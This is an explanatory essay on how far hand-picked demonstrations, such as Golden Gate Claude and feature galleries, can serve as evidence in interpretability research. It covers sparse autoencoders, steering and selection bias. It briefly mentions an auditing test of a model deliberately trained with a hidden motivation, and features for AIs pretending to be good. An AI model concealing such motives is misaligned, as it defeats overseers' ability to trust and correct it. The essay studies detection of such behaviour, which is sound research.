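# Vivid demonstrations as evidence for AI alignment methods

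## What a demonstration is and what it is asked to show

For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most questions. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it advised driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Anthropic's researchers produced this behavior by finding a pattern in the chatbot's internal numbers that accompanied mentions of the bridge, and holding that pattern at a high level while the chatbot ran. They had not instructed the chatbot to behave this way or retrained it. The company presented the result as a sign that its researchers were beginning to understand how such systems work, and wrote that, with further research, the same techniques might help make AI models safer.

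Arguments of this form are common in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend. A *qualitative demonstration* is one or a few examples that researchers show as evidence that a method works, without measuring how often such results occur. It may be a conversation with an altered chatbot, or a diagram of how a network arrived at one answer. Many of the best-known cases come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and they are hard to judge without knowing roughly how researchers make them.

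### Activations and features

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. A chatbot is a language model with further training in conversation. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list, and the model uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the model's *activations*. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), nobody can easily read them in raw form.

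A list of numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A *feature* is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The further the arrow reaches in the bridge direction, the more strongly the bridge is supposed to be present in what the model is processing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the bridge chatbot, starts from two hypotheses about such directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. If so, a single number in the list takes part in many unrelated concepts, and inspecting the numbers one at a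 time is of little use. The paper calls the theory useful but says it has had little testing.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows in advance which directions matter, so researchers train a small second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to find candidates. It takes in an activation $x$ from the model under study and outputs an approximate copy built from a few entries in a large dictionary.

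The encoder comes first. For each of the $F$ entries in the dictionary it computes how active that entry is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that most entries stay at exactly zero on most inputs. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active entries, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant $b$:

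$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that increases with feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activities tiny and directions long.

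A toy example shows the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a low penalty. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0), labelled "bridges"; (0, 1), labelled "San Francisco"; and (0.6, 0.8), labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". The encoder weights equal the directions, with offsets of −4, −4 and −0.5, and the decoder's constant is zero. The encoder's sums are −1, 0 and 4.5, so after the ReLU only "Golden Gate Bridge" is active, at 4.5. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. Reconstructing $x$ exactly would give a loss of 7 with "bridges" at 3 and "San Francisco" at 4, or 5 with "Golden Gate Bridge" alone at 5. Training therefore favours a single feature at a slightly low value. Templeton and colleagues list this underestimate,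 called shrinkage, among the known faults of the method.

The real dictionaries were much bigger. The largest had about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on each token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

The loss makes no use of what a feature means, so the labels in the toy case had no effect on it, and labels never do. People or other language models add them afterwards by reading the texts on which a feature is most active. A *feature gallery* is a set of features that researchers have selected and displayed, each with its label and its top texts or images. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted interpretability but had no principled way to measure it directly, so they used reconstruction plus sparsity as a proxy.

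### Steering, probes and circuits

The texts that activate a feature most strongly show what it responds to, but not whether the model uses it, since a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no effect. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and observing what happens to the output.

The simplest way is addition. Pick a direction $d$ and a coefficient $\alpha$, and replace each activation $x$ with

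$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the guide to a public website where anyone can steer open models, lists adding the direction as the default method. A negative coefficient pushes the model away from the concept. The direction can come from an SAE, or from averaging the activations on texts that show the concept and subtracting the average on texts that do not.

*Clamping* holds a feature at a fixed value $c$ whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set the one feature to $c$ inside the reconstruction, and put the error back. The net effect is

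$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. In the toy case, adding 10 units of "Golden Gate Bridge" to (3, 4) gives (9, 12). Clamping the feature at 10 gives (6.3, 8.4), because it already stood at 4.5. On an input where the feature is silent the two methods do the same thing.

What a steered answer can show depends on how strongly the feature was steered. In the paper's bridge example, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at ten times the highest value it had reached in the SAE's training data. They report that interesting results usually required values outside the observed range, and that values as extreme as a hundred times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. No text in that dataset had put the model in the steered state, so the example is good evidence that the direction has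 an effect but weaker evidence about what it does at normal activation levels.

A *linear probe* reads a model's activations without changing them. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and trains a simple classifier on the activations they produce. The classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and converts the result to a probability. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the SAE as the reverse of this process, since its builder accepts whatever directions training finds instead of choosing a property and looking for its direction. A probe can be highly accurate at detecting information that the model never uses, which is one reason the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes as clues that don't by themselves explain a mechanism. A reliable probe may still be enough for someone who only wants to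 detect the property.

A *circuit* is a set of connected model components that researchers say carries out one piece of behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a causal subgraph, meaning the parts of the model's computation that produce the behaviour and the influences between them. The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions, in which researchers disable or replace a part and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Because such components usually contribute to several unrelated behaviours, their circuits tend to be dense and hard to read, so many researchers now use SAE features as the parts instead. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of a feature-based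 circuit for one output on one prompt, with arrows showing how the features influence each other.

### Existence, rate and usefulness

People use demonstrations made with these tools to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The existence claim is that an effect occurs at least once. The rate claim is that it occurs in a stated share of cases. The usefulness claim is that the method does a job people care about better than simpler methods do.

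The bridge chatbot is close to the best possible evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet's activations contain a direction that makes the model talk about the bridge when clamped, since anyone who tried the chatbot could watch it happen. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their goal for their first batch of features, which included this one, was "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist". Establishing what the direction represents is a further step. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reasoning. Text and pictures of the bridge activate the direction, and amplifying it produces talk of the bridge, so researchers hypothesise that it corresponds to the concept of the bridge. "Hypothesise" seems the right verb, since the feature was also active, more weakly, on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

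The success rate of steering could mean the share of prompts on which the steered chatbot mentions the bridge and still answers the question, the share of the 34 million features that steer as cleanly as the bridge feature, or the share of other language models in which steering works. Anthropic's "most queries" is a rough estimate of the first rate, for one feature in one model. The transcripts can't be used to estimate the other two.

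To judge whether a method is useful, we need a task and something to compare the method with. A *baseline* is the simple alternative against which researchers measure a method. For making a chatbot mention a bridge, the obvious baseline is to ask it to. Anthropic's announcement mentions this alternative only to distinguish it from what the company did, which was to make a "precise, surgical change" to the activations rather than tell Claude to play-act. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but it has no bearing on which approach does the job better.

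Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, made the missing comparison on a different model. Working at the AI company Hugging Face, he rebuilt the demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. With some tuning he got a chatbot that kept returning to the tower, so the existence claim held up outside Anthropic. He also gave an unaltered copy of the model a written instruction, a few sentences long, to refer to the tower in every reply. The instructed copy did better than the steered one at mentioning the tower, answering the question and writing fluent English. The result might have been different on Claude 3 Sonnet, which is far larger. Still, Louapre's steering worked and did worse than a written instruction, so a successful demonstration of an effect cannot replace a comparison.

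Templeton and colleagues ran a small comparison between feature steering and steering vectors built from only one or two example texts per side. They took seven cases in which feature steering had worked. The vectors did about as well in two of them and gave no useful steering in the other five. No result could have counted against features, because the sample excluded any concept that the vectors steered well and the feature steered badly. They note that steering vectors might match or beat features if given more examples, and they leave a rigorous comparison to later work.

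To support the usefulness claim, a method must have *systematic usefulness*, meaning that it does at least as well as the best simple alternative, on a task defined without reference to the method, over inputs its developers did not choose. The comparison is with the best alternative because almost anything can beat a weak one. The condition on the task rules out scores such as reconstruction error, which is sensible to measure while building an SAE but isn't why anyone wants one. The condition on inputs prevents people with a stake in the result from choosing the examples. *AxBench*, a benchmark run on open models, roughly fits this standard. It compares prompting, retraining and changes to the activations on two tasks: getting a model to talk about or avoid a topic, and detecting whether a passage contains that topic.

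A method can meet this standard on one task and fail it on another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across many behaviours. Steering produced hallucination (invented facts) scores more than 60 points higher than prompting did, but scored 40 to 60 points lower on playing a doctor or Marie Curie. A demonstration from either end of that range would badly mislead someone who saw only that one.

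Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that steering is the wrong test. Templeton and colleagues expected features to be most valuable for finding abstractions that nobody had thought to look for, using a dictionary that is trained once, whereas a probe or a steering vector needs new examples for each concept. Prompting is poorly suited to this kind of discovery, because the person writing the prompt must already know what to ask about. But researchers can test discovery with a comparison too. In 2026 Anthropic did so for natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that turns activations into readable text. An auditor had to identify a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools available. Unlike a transcript,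 this task provides a right answer that does not depend on the tool, although the test used only one target model, which Anthropic had built.

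## What a chosen example can prove: the arguments

In most interpretability work, unlike in Anthropic's auditing test, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and often nobody is sure what to ask. In their March 2024 Anthropic essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers in this position should rely on qualitative results much more than scientists in older fields do.

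### Why young sciences look before they measure

Biologists saw cells long before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. Spectral lines, the bands of colour characteristic of each element, were a curiosity until Niels Bohr used them to work out how electrons behave in atoms. In both cases scientists had to know what was there before they could measure it usefully. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still finding out what is there, since its researchers dispute even whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. Most of these researchers trained in mature disciplines, where they could trust the standard measures, and that habit may mislead them in interpretability.

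One danger is that a summary number hides what matters. The essay's example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of eleven points each that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have nearly the same averages, spread and correlation (about 0.82), but they look very different on a graph. The first is a loose cloud around a sloping line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie along a line and one lies well off it. In the fourth, ten points lie on a vertical line, and a single distant point produces the whole correlation.

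A second argument, made by Olah and Jermyn, is that a single number carries too little information to suggest an idea nobody has had. Measurements work well for choosing between theories that scientists already have. For example, scientists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a specific rival, because the two theories predict different values. But a nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to know what powers the Sun could have tested every available theory and still been wrong, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn believe interpretability is closer to that physicist's situation.

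They object to papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it with great care. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's phrase for work with the outward form of science and little of the substance. They don't object to measurement itself, but error bars show only how precisely someone measured the metric, and they could be just as small if it were the wrong metric.

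### The tanh case

The essay's evidence for this complaint comes from Anthropic's own work on sparse autoencoders. The usual sparsity penalty causes shrinkage, which left "Golden Gate Bridge" at 4.5 instead of 5 in the toy example. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in the February issue, describes an attempt to cure it with a penalty that levels off:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activity, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The slope of this curve is $A\,\mathrm{sech}^2(Bf)$, which is close to $A$ when $f$ is near zero and close to zero when $f$ is large. Training therefore still pushes a barely active feature towards zero but hardly shrinks a strongly active one. With $A = B = 1$, the best value in the toy example rises from 4.5 to about 4.9999.

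The new penalty did better on the summary measures, often by a wide margin. For a given number of active features per token, the model kept more of its ability to predict text when the researchers replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. But when they read the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Far more of the features were active very often, and the most frequent were active over 10% of the time. The researchers couldn't fix this despite considerable effort, and they put the approach aside.

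Olah and Jermyn cite the case as one where a team relied on misleading numbers and corrected the mistake by inspection. Their account is fair, but it predates the team's numerical tests of interpretability. The team had built these by August 2024 because, without a systematic measure, it could not tell whether newer autoencoder designs were real improvements. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two of the tests. In one, Claude is given the texts that most strongly activate a feature and predicts which of two sentences will also activate it. The sentences are nearly identical, but only one contains a particular concept. In the other, Claude is given the top texts for two features and predicts which feature a new text will activate.

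When the team tried the tanh penalty again, the problem had gone, and the frequently active features were about as interpretable as those of other designs. The researchers guessed that other changes to their training procedure were responsible, but did not run experiments to confirm this. By January 2025 a tanh penalty was part of the team's standard recipe, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

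So by inspection, the team judged the dictionaries it read correctly but predicted poorly how the penalty would do. The new tests also have a weakness, because the team chose its metrics from a larger set on the grounds that they improved as training loss fell, which assumes that a lower loss means better features. All of this comes from informal notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The case is a good illustration of how a metric can mislead, but weak evidence that inspection is generally better than metrics.

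### The signal of structure

To use observation as evidence, researchers need a way to tell a real finding from a coincidence that looks like one. Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, a pattern too complex to be noise that also cannot have come from the instrument or any other outside source. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. Unlike a significance test, which checks whether one predicted effect is bigger than chance would produce, this approach relies on a pattern nobody predicted, and the pattern is complex enough to rule out chance without a calculation.

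Their leading example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of the cells in cork. They also cite images from DeepDream, a Google technique that alters a picture to make parts of a network more active, until eyes and animal faces fill it. A third example is the connection weights between *curve detectors*, neurons that respond to curved lines in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. They argue that such findings hold up even if someone cherry-picked them. Hooke saw cells in cork even if he also looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out.

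Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose, for illustration, that noise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a pattern this elaborate in any single observation. Someone who makes 500 observations and publishes the best one raises that chance to at most 500 in a trillion, or one in two billion. Selection multiplies the probability of a fluke by no more than the number of attempts, so if a pattern is improbable enough in one observation, noise is still unlikely to produce it in many.

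The calculation covers only noise, whereas a faulty procedure may produce an artefact every time. Olah and Jermyn concede this for saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Some of these maps look richly structured mostly because the underlying photograph is, and many hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. Olah and Jermyn conclude that the maps may still show something about the network, but that their structure cannot be evidence of this. A feature gallery raises a similar worry, because people wrote the texts in it, and those texts would be meaningful however they were selected.

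Electron microscopists found bag-shaped folds of membrane in certain bacteria and named them mesosomes. For 15 years they took images of specimens prepared by various techniques as evidence that mesosomes existed, then concluded that the preparation had created the folds. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the episode discredits agreement between techniques as a test of what is real. *Defending Robustness* (1994) replies that the wider body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to rely on it. On either account, specialists believed for years in an artefact that was neither random nor simple. The definition of the signal of structure excludes such artefacts, but the microscopists could not use it to rule out the mesosome until they knew what their preparation did to the specimens.

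The discoverers in the essay's best examples also did more than look. Hooke's drawing of cork in *Micrographia* needed no error bars, but it came with a measurement and a check on other plants. He reports that he could not be sure he saw pores in his first piece, so he cut a thinner slice and lit it differently. He then counted about 60 cells in an eighteenth of an inch, or 1,080 to the inch, and calculated that a cubic inch held 1,259,712,000. He found much the same texture in elder pith, fennel, carrots and ferns, and he used the closed, air-filled cells to explain why cork floats and springs back.

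The curve detectors have a similar history. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. For instance, they showed the neurons artificial curves at many angles, and rotated images until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built curve detectors by hand from their account of how the natural ones work, and the artificial neurons responded to test curves in roughly the same way. If the account had been badly wrong, the copies would probably have failed. Much of the confidence people now have in these examples comes from this later work, so they are weaker support for trusting a striking picture that has had no follow-up work yet.

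### Leavitt and Morcos on unverified intuition

Four years before the essay, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), by two researchers at Facebook, criticized the field for too often relying on pictures without checking two assumptions. The first is that the method shows something meaningful about the model, and the second is that the chosen examples are typical of whatever they illustrate.

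Intuition can mislead in spaces with many dimensions. Most people picture a normal distribution as a bell, or in two dimensions as a hill, with most of the points near the middle. But the distance of a typical point from the centre grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the variation in that distance stays about the same. With 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of one in each, nearly every point lies in a thin shell about 32 units from the centre, give or take one or two. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so anyone who reasons about them from a flat diagram could be misled in the same way.

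Leavitt and Morcos argue that pictures make this worse, because a striking image gives a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful. They borrow an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. When an algorithm generates the one image that should excite the neuron most, the result may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that actually activates it. Leavitt and Morcos also compare inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people look at inkblots and report what is already on their minds. Researchers who inspect images by eye can cherry-pick without intending to deceive.

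Even an accurate example can suggest the wrong conclusion. In 2017 researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment (whether a text was positive or negative) in a network trained only to predict text. Others later disabled that neuron and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so it did not depend on the neuron in the way a reader might have assumed. Leavitt and Morcos note that removing one neuron from a finished network is a limited test, since other neurons may carry the same information. They also cite a language study in which disabling selective neurons did more damage than disabling less selective ones.

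Their main diagnosis is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, and they show how to repair one in stages. The first version is that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is undefined. The next version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This prediction can fail, but they rate it as weak because selective neurons may arise by chance or may exist without mattering. A better version predicts that disabling selective neurons will reduce accuracy.

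The strongest predictions specify which neurons and which images they cover. If the network relies on individual curve-selective neurons, then disabling them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and disabling more selective neurons should reduce it more. If it relies instead on curve information spread across many neurons, then removing a direction that spans all of them should reduce accuracy more than disabling neurons one at a time. Writing these predictions down before the experiment commits researchers to an interpretation of each result.

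Researchers should also "question their wow" by comparing a striking example with a baseline, showing where it falls among all the other examples, and evaluating their methods quantitatively where they can. If an explanation is supposed to help people, researchers should test whether it does, since user studies of saliency maps had found little or no benefit.

Leavitt and Morcos still call intuition "an indispensable first step" and accept that some methods resist quantification. But their advice is most useful to someone who already has a hypothesis to sharpen. Olah and Jermyn have the stronger argument on this point, because the ladder of hypotheses about selective neurons starts from the idea of selective neurons, which someone had to notice by looking.

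Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to current research in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They find that work based on interventions comes closer to the standard than heat maps did, because it more often makes predictions that could fail. Many claims still fall short. Steering one feature may change several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several different features may also seem to produce the same behaviour. *Position* (2026), a call for firmer foundations in explainability research, cites a 2023 review which found that one in three papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone.

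### Six successes out of 200

How much a chosen example proves depends on what it is meant to rule out. Suppose steering tool A succeeds on 90% of prompts and tool B on 5%. Each tool's team tries 200 prompts and publishes six successes. A reader who sees one set of six, without knowing which tool produced it, wants to know how strongly it suggests that the tool was A.

The right measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such a gallery if the tool is A, divided by the probability of seeing it if the tool is B. Tool A will produce about 180 successes, so its team is certain, for practical purposes, to find six. Tool B will produce about ten on average, and its team needs only six of them. The probability that B succeeds exactly $k$ times is

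$$P(k) = \binom{200}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{200-k}$$

For $k$ from 0 to 5 this gives roughly 0.00004, 0.0004, 0.002, 0.007, 0.017 and 0.036, which add up to 0.062, the chance that Team B falls short. Team B therefore fills its gallery about 94% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.938, or about 1.07. A reader who began at even odds should put the chance that the tool is A at just under 52%.

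If someone draws six prompts at random and the tool succeeds on all of them, each success is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely under A as under B, so the six together favour A by $18^6$, or about 34 million to one. Five random successes and one failure still favour A by $18^5 \times (0.10 / 0.95)$, or about 199,000 to one, which is far better evidence for A than a gallery of hand-picked successes.

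The strength of the evidence also depends on how many prompts each team tried. If each had tried only 20, B would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding six successes, and the same six hand-picked examples would favour A by about 3,000 to one. A team that chooses its examples can still make them informative by stating how many prompts it tried.

The calculation assumes that prompts are independent and that B's successes look as good as A's. Real tools may differ in how impressive their best results are, which would make a gallery somewhat more informative. But if the alternative to A is a tool that never works, a single genuine success rules it out, however many failures the team left unpublished. Hooke's drawing was this kind of evidence because the rival hypothesis was that cork had no cells.

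A careful reader probably could not detect the selection by studying the examples. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in statements such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan". Usually several such statements are true at once, and a lender might cite income to avoid revealing that a change of gender would also have sufficed. The researchers count an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the one ranked highest by the provider's real criterion. On standard quality measures, cherry-picked explanations were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, because ordinary explanations already varied so much. Selection was often hard to detect even with full access to the procedure, partly because a provider can choose a criterion afterwards that ranks the preferred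 explanation first. The researchers therefore put more faith in standard, reproducible procedures than in detection after the fact. Team B's gallery belongs to a different field but poses the same problem, since all six of its successes are genuine.

### Discoveries or task scores

There is little dispute that an example can prove that something exists. Leavitt and Morcos accept this, and merely think it is usually a weak result. Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue over how to interpret the curve-detector weights, but that something is clearly there. People can see that something exists and still be wrong about how it arises. Olah and colleagues recount that Theodor Schwann claimed in 1839 that cells are the basic units of living things, which was right, and that they form rather as crystals do, which was badly wrong.

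The remaining disagreement is about what makes a method good. Olah and colleagues would study a neural network as biologists study an organism, and judge the work by whether it yields true statements. They regret that evaluations so often ask whether a method is useful instead. They still want claims that can be tested, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Leavitt and Morcos could accept nearly all of that, but they would also want to know whether an explanation helps the people it is meant for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* differs more sharply from Olah and colleagues. It measures progress by results on proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for the problems researchers ultimately want to solve, so even a true and surprising discovery doesn't count as progress until it improves those results.

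Defenders of discovery answer that the benefits may come late. Olah and colleagues say that microscopes languished for around fifty years before Hooke's book. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists more recent examples. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for one family of language models, and work on register tokens, extra slots in the input that a network can use as scratch space, improved image models. A task score taken on the day of the discovery could easily have missed such benefits. But the list leaves out discoveries that led nowhere, so it has the same limitation as team B's gallery. To learn how often discoveries turn out to be useful, someone would have to list them as they appear and follow every one.

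## Golden Gate Claude and the feature gallery it came from

Golden Gate Claude began as one entry in a feature gallery. Templeton and colleagues described how they chose the gallery's features in enough detail for a reader to judge the choice. They also ran some tests on features that nobody had picked.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The team had published a smaller gallery eight months earlier. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and put the features online for anyone to browse. These included features for DNA sequences, uppercase text and surnames in citations, according to Anthropic's public summary of the 2024 paper. Labels like these are easy to check, because a simple program can recognise a DNA sequence. The researchers could calculate how likely such text was when the feature was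 active, compared with all other text.

The blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced the 2023 paper to general readers as a claim to have looked inside an AI, which nobody had been able to do before. But the model in that paper had only one layer and had learned very little, and many people worried that the method would fail on the large models in common use. The 2024 paper was an attempt to find out whether it would.

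"Scaling Monosemanticity" studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The team trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, on activations from the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The reconstructions missed as much as 35% of the variance in those activations, and a gallery of features could not show the missing part.

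Many of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers called these dead. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left roughly 12 million live features in the largest dictionary, which contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

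The dictionary size the researchers chose for the autoencoder also affects what counts as one feature. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original.

A gallery of features can't show which concepts a dictionary has missed. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They tested the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that dictionaries were more likely to miss rarer concepts. A dictionary had a 50% chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have the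 same chance of containing a concept that appears once per billion tokens.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to find rare and dangerous ideas in a model, though a combination of features may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify.

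### How examples reached the gallery

Nobody could read through millions of features, so the team searched for the ones they wanted. They usually gave the model a short prompt and looked at which features were most active. The now famous Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next most active were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. For harder concepts, the researchers used sets of prompts, some of them written by Claude on themes like AIs pretending to be good. They kept the features that were active on every prompt in the set and inactive on contrasting prompts.

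The paper opens with four features, which represent the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues say they chose these because they were straightforward to interpret, partly to make automated scoring more reliable. They also say they did not intend the four to represent the whole dictionary.

To choose the texts printed beside each feature, the researchers ran the model on The Pile and Common Crawl, two public text collections, and ranked the texts by how strongly they activated that feature. The printed examples all come from the top 20. For the bridge feature, every printed snippet contains the words "Golden Gate". The researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

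Readers could click on a feature's number to see a larger set of texts, including random ones. To build this set, the team divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into equal bands and sampled from each. This is much better than showing only the top 20 texts, but it isn't a plain random sample. If a feature is weakly active far more often than it is strongly active, sampling this way over-represents strong activations. An online catalogue also let readers browse 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary, so they could look beyond the features the team had chosen to highlight.

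Neither text collection contained the question-and-answer conversations Anthropic had used to train Claude as an assistant. The gallery therefore shows what activates a feature on ordinary web pages, whereas most of the paper's steering examples are conversations. It doesn't show, for example, how the bridge feature behaves when a user asks for a recipe. Researchers who had studied BERT, an earlier language model, also had reason to distrust top examples from a single collection.

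### Scoring the labels

To check the four opening labels, the team sampled about 1,000 activations of each feature and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, grade how well the label fitted the text on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the label was completely irrelevant, and a 1 meant it was only vaguely related, or related to something far from the highlighted words. A 2 meant it was loosely related to the highlighted words or relevant to text near them, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified the text. The researchers also checked some of the grades by hand.

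Where the features were strongly active, Claude 3 Opus judged all the texts highly consistent with the labels. The fit got worse as activation weakened. The transport feature, for instance, responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

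Both descriptions can be true at once. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, strongly on 40 and weakly on 960. All 40 of the strong activations are about the bridge, but only a quarter of the weak ones are, or 240. The label then fits only 280 of the 1,000 tokens, or 28%, even though it fits all of the 20 strongest.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak cases. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond slightly to related ideas. The dictionary may have separated the concepts badly. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The researchers doubt that very weak activations mean much, and note that rounding them down to zero can improve the fit without much harm to the reconstruction. They also argue that accuracy matters most for the largest activations,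 because these have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

That argument is plausible for a single feature, but activation strength is a poor guide to which features matter. On two prompts, the team switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's answer changed. The correlation between a feature's activity and its effect was 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers had the largest effects on the answer "Sacramento", yet the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity. A faster estimate of each feature's influence had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked" and say that the same analysis found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

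The rubric also tests only whether the concept is present when the feature is active, which the researchers call specificity, and not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the latter harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each one. Whether a feature activates every time its concept appears would matter more to someone who wanted to use features to detect dangerous content, since a feature with perfect specificity can still miss most cases.

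### What happened with features nobody picked

The best evidence about typical features comes from random samples. The researchers examined 50 random features and 50 random neurons, which are the model's built-in units. The neurons looked much less interpretable than the features and typically responded to several unrelated things.

They then automated the comparison, using 100 features and 100 neurons. Claude 3 Opus read texts that activated a feature or neuron, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict activity on texts it had not seen. An explanation that captured something real should produce accurate predictions. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons. Features also scored higher on the 0-to-3 rubric.

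A separate check showed that the autoencoder had not merely rediscovered the neurons. For 82% of the features examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

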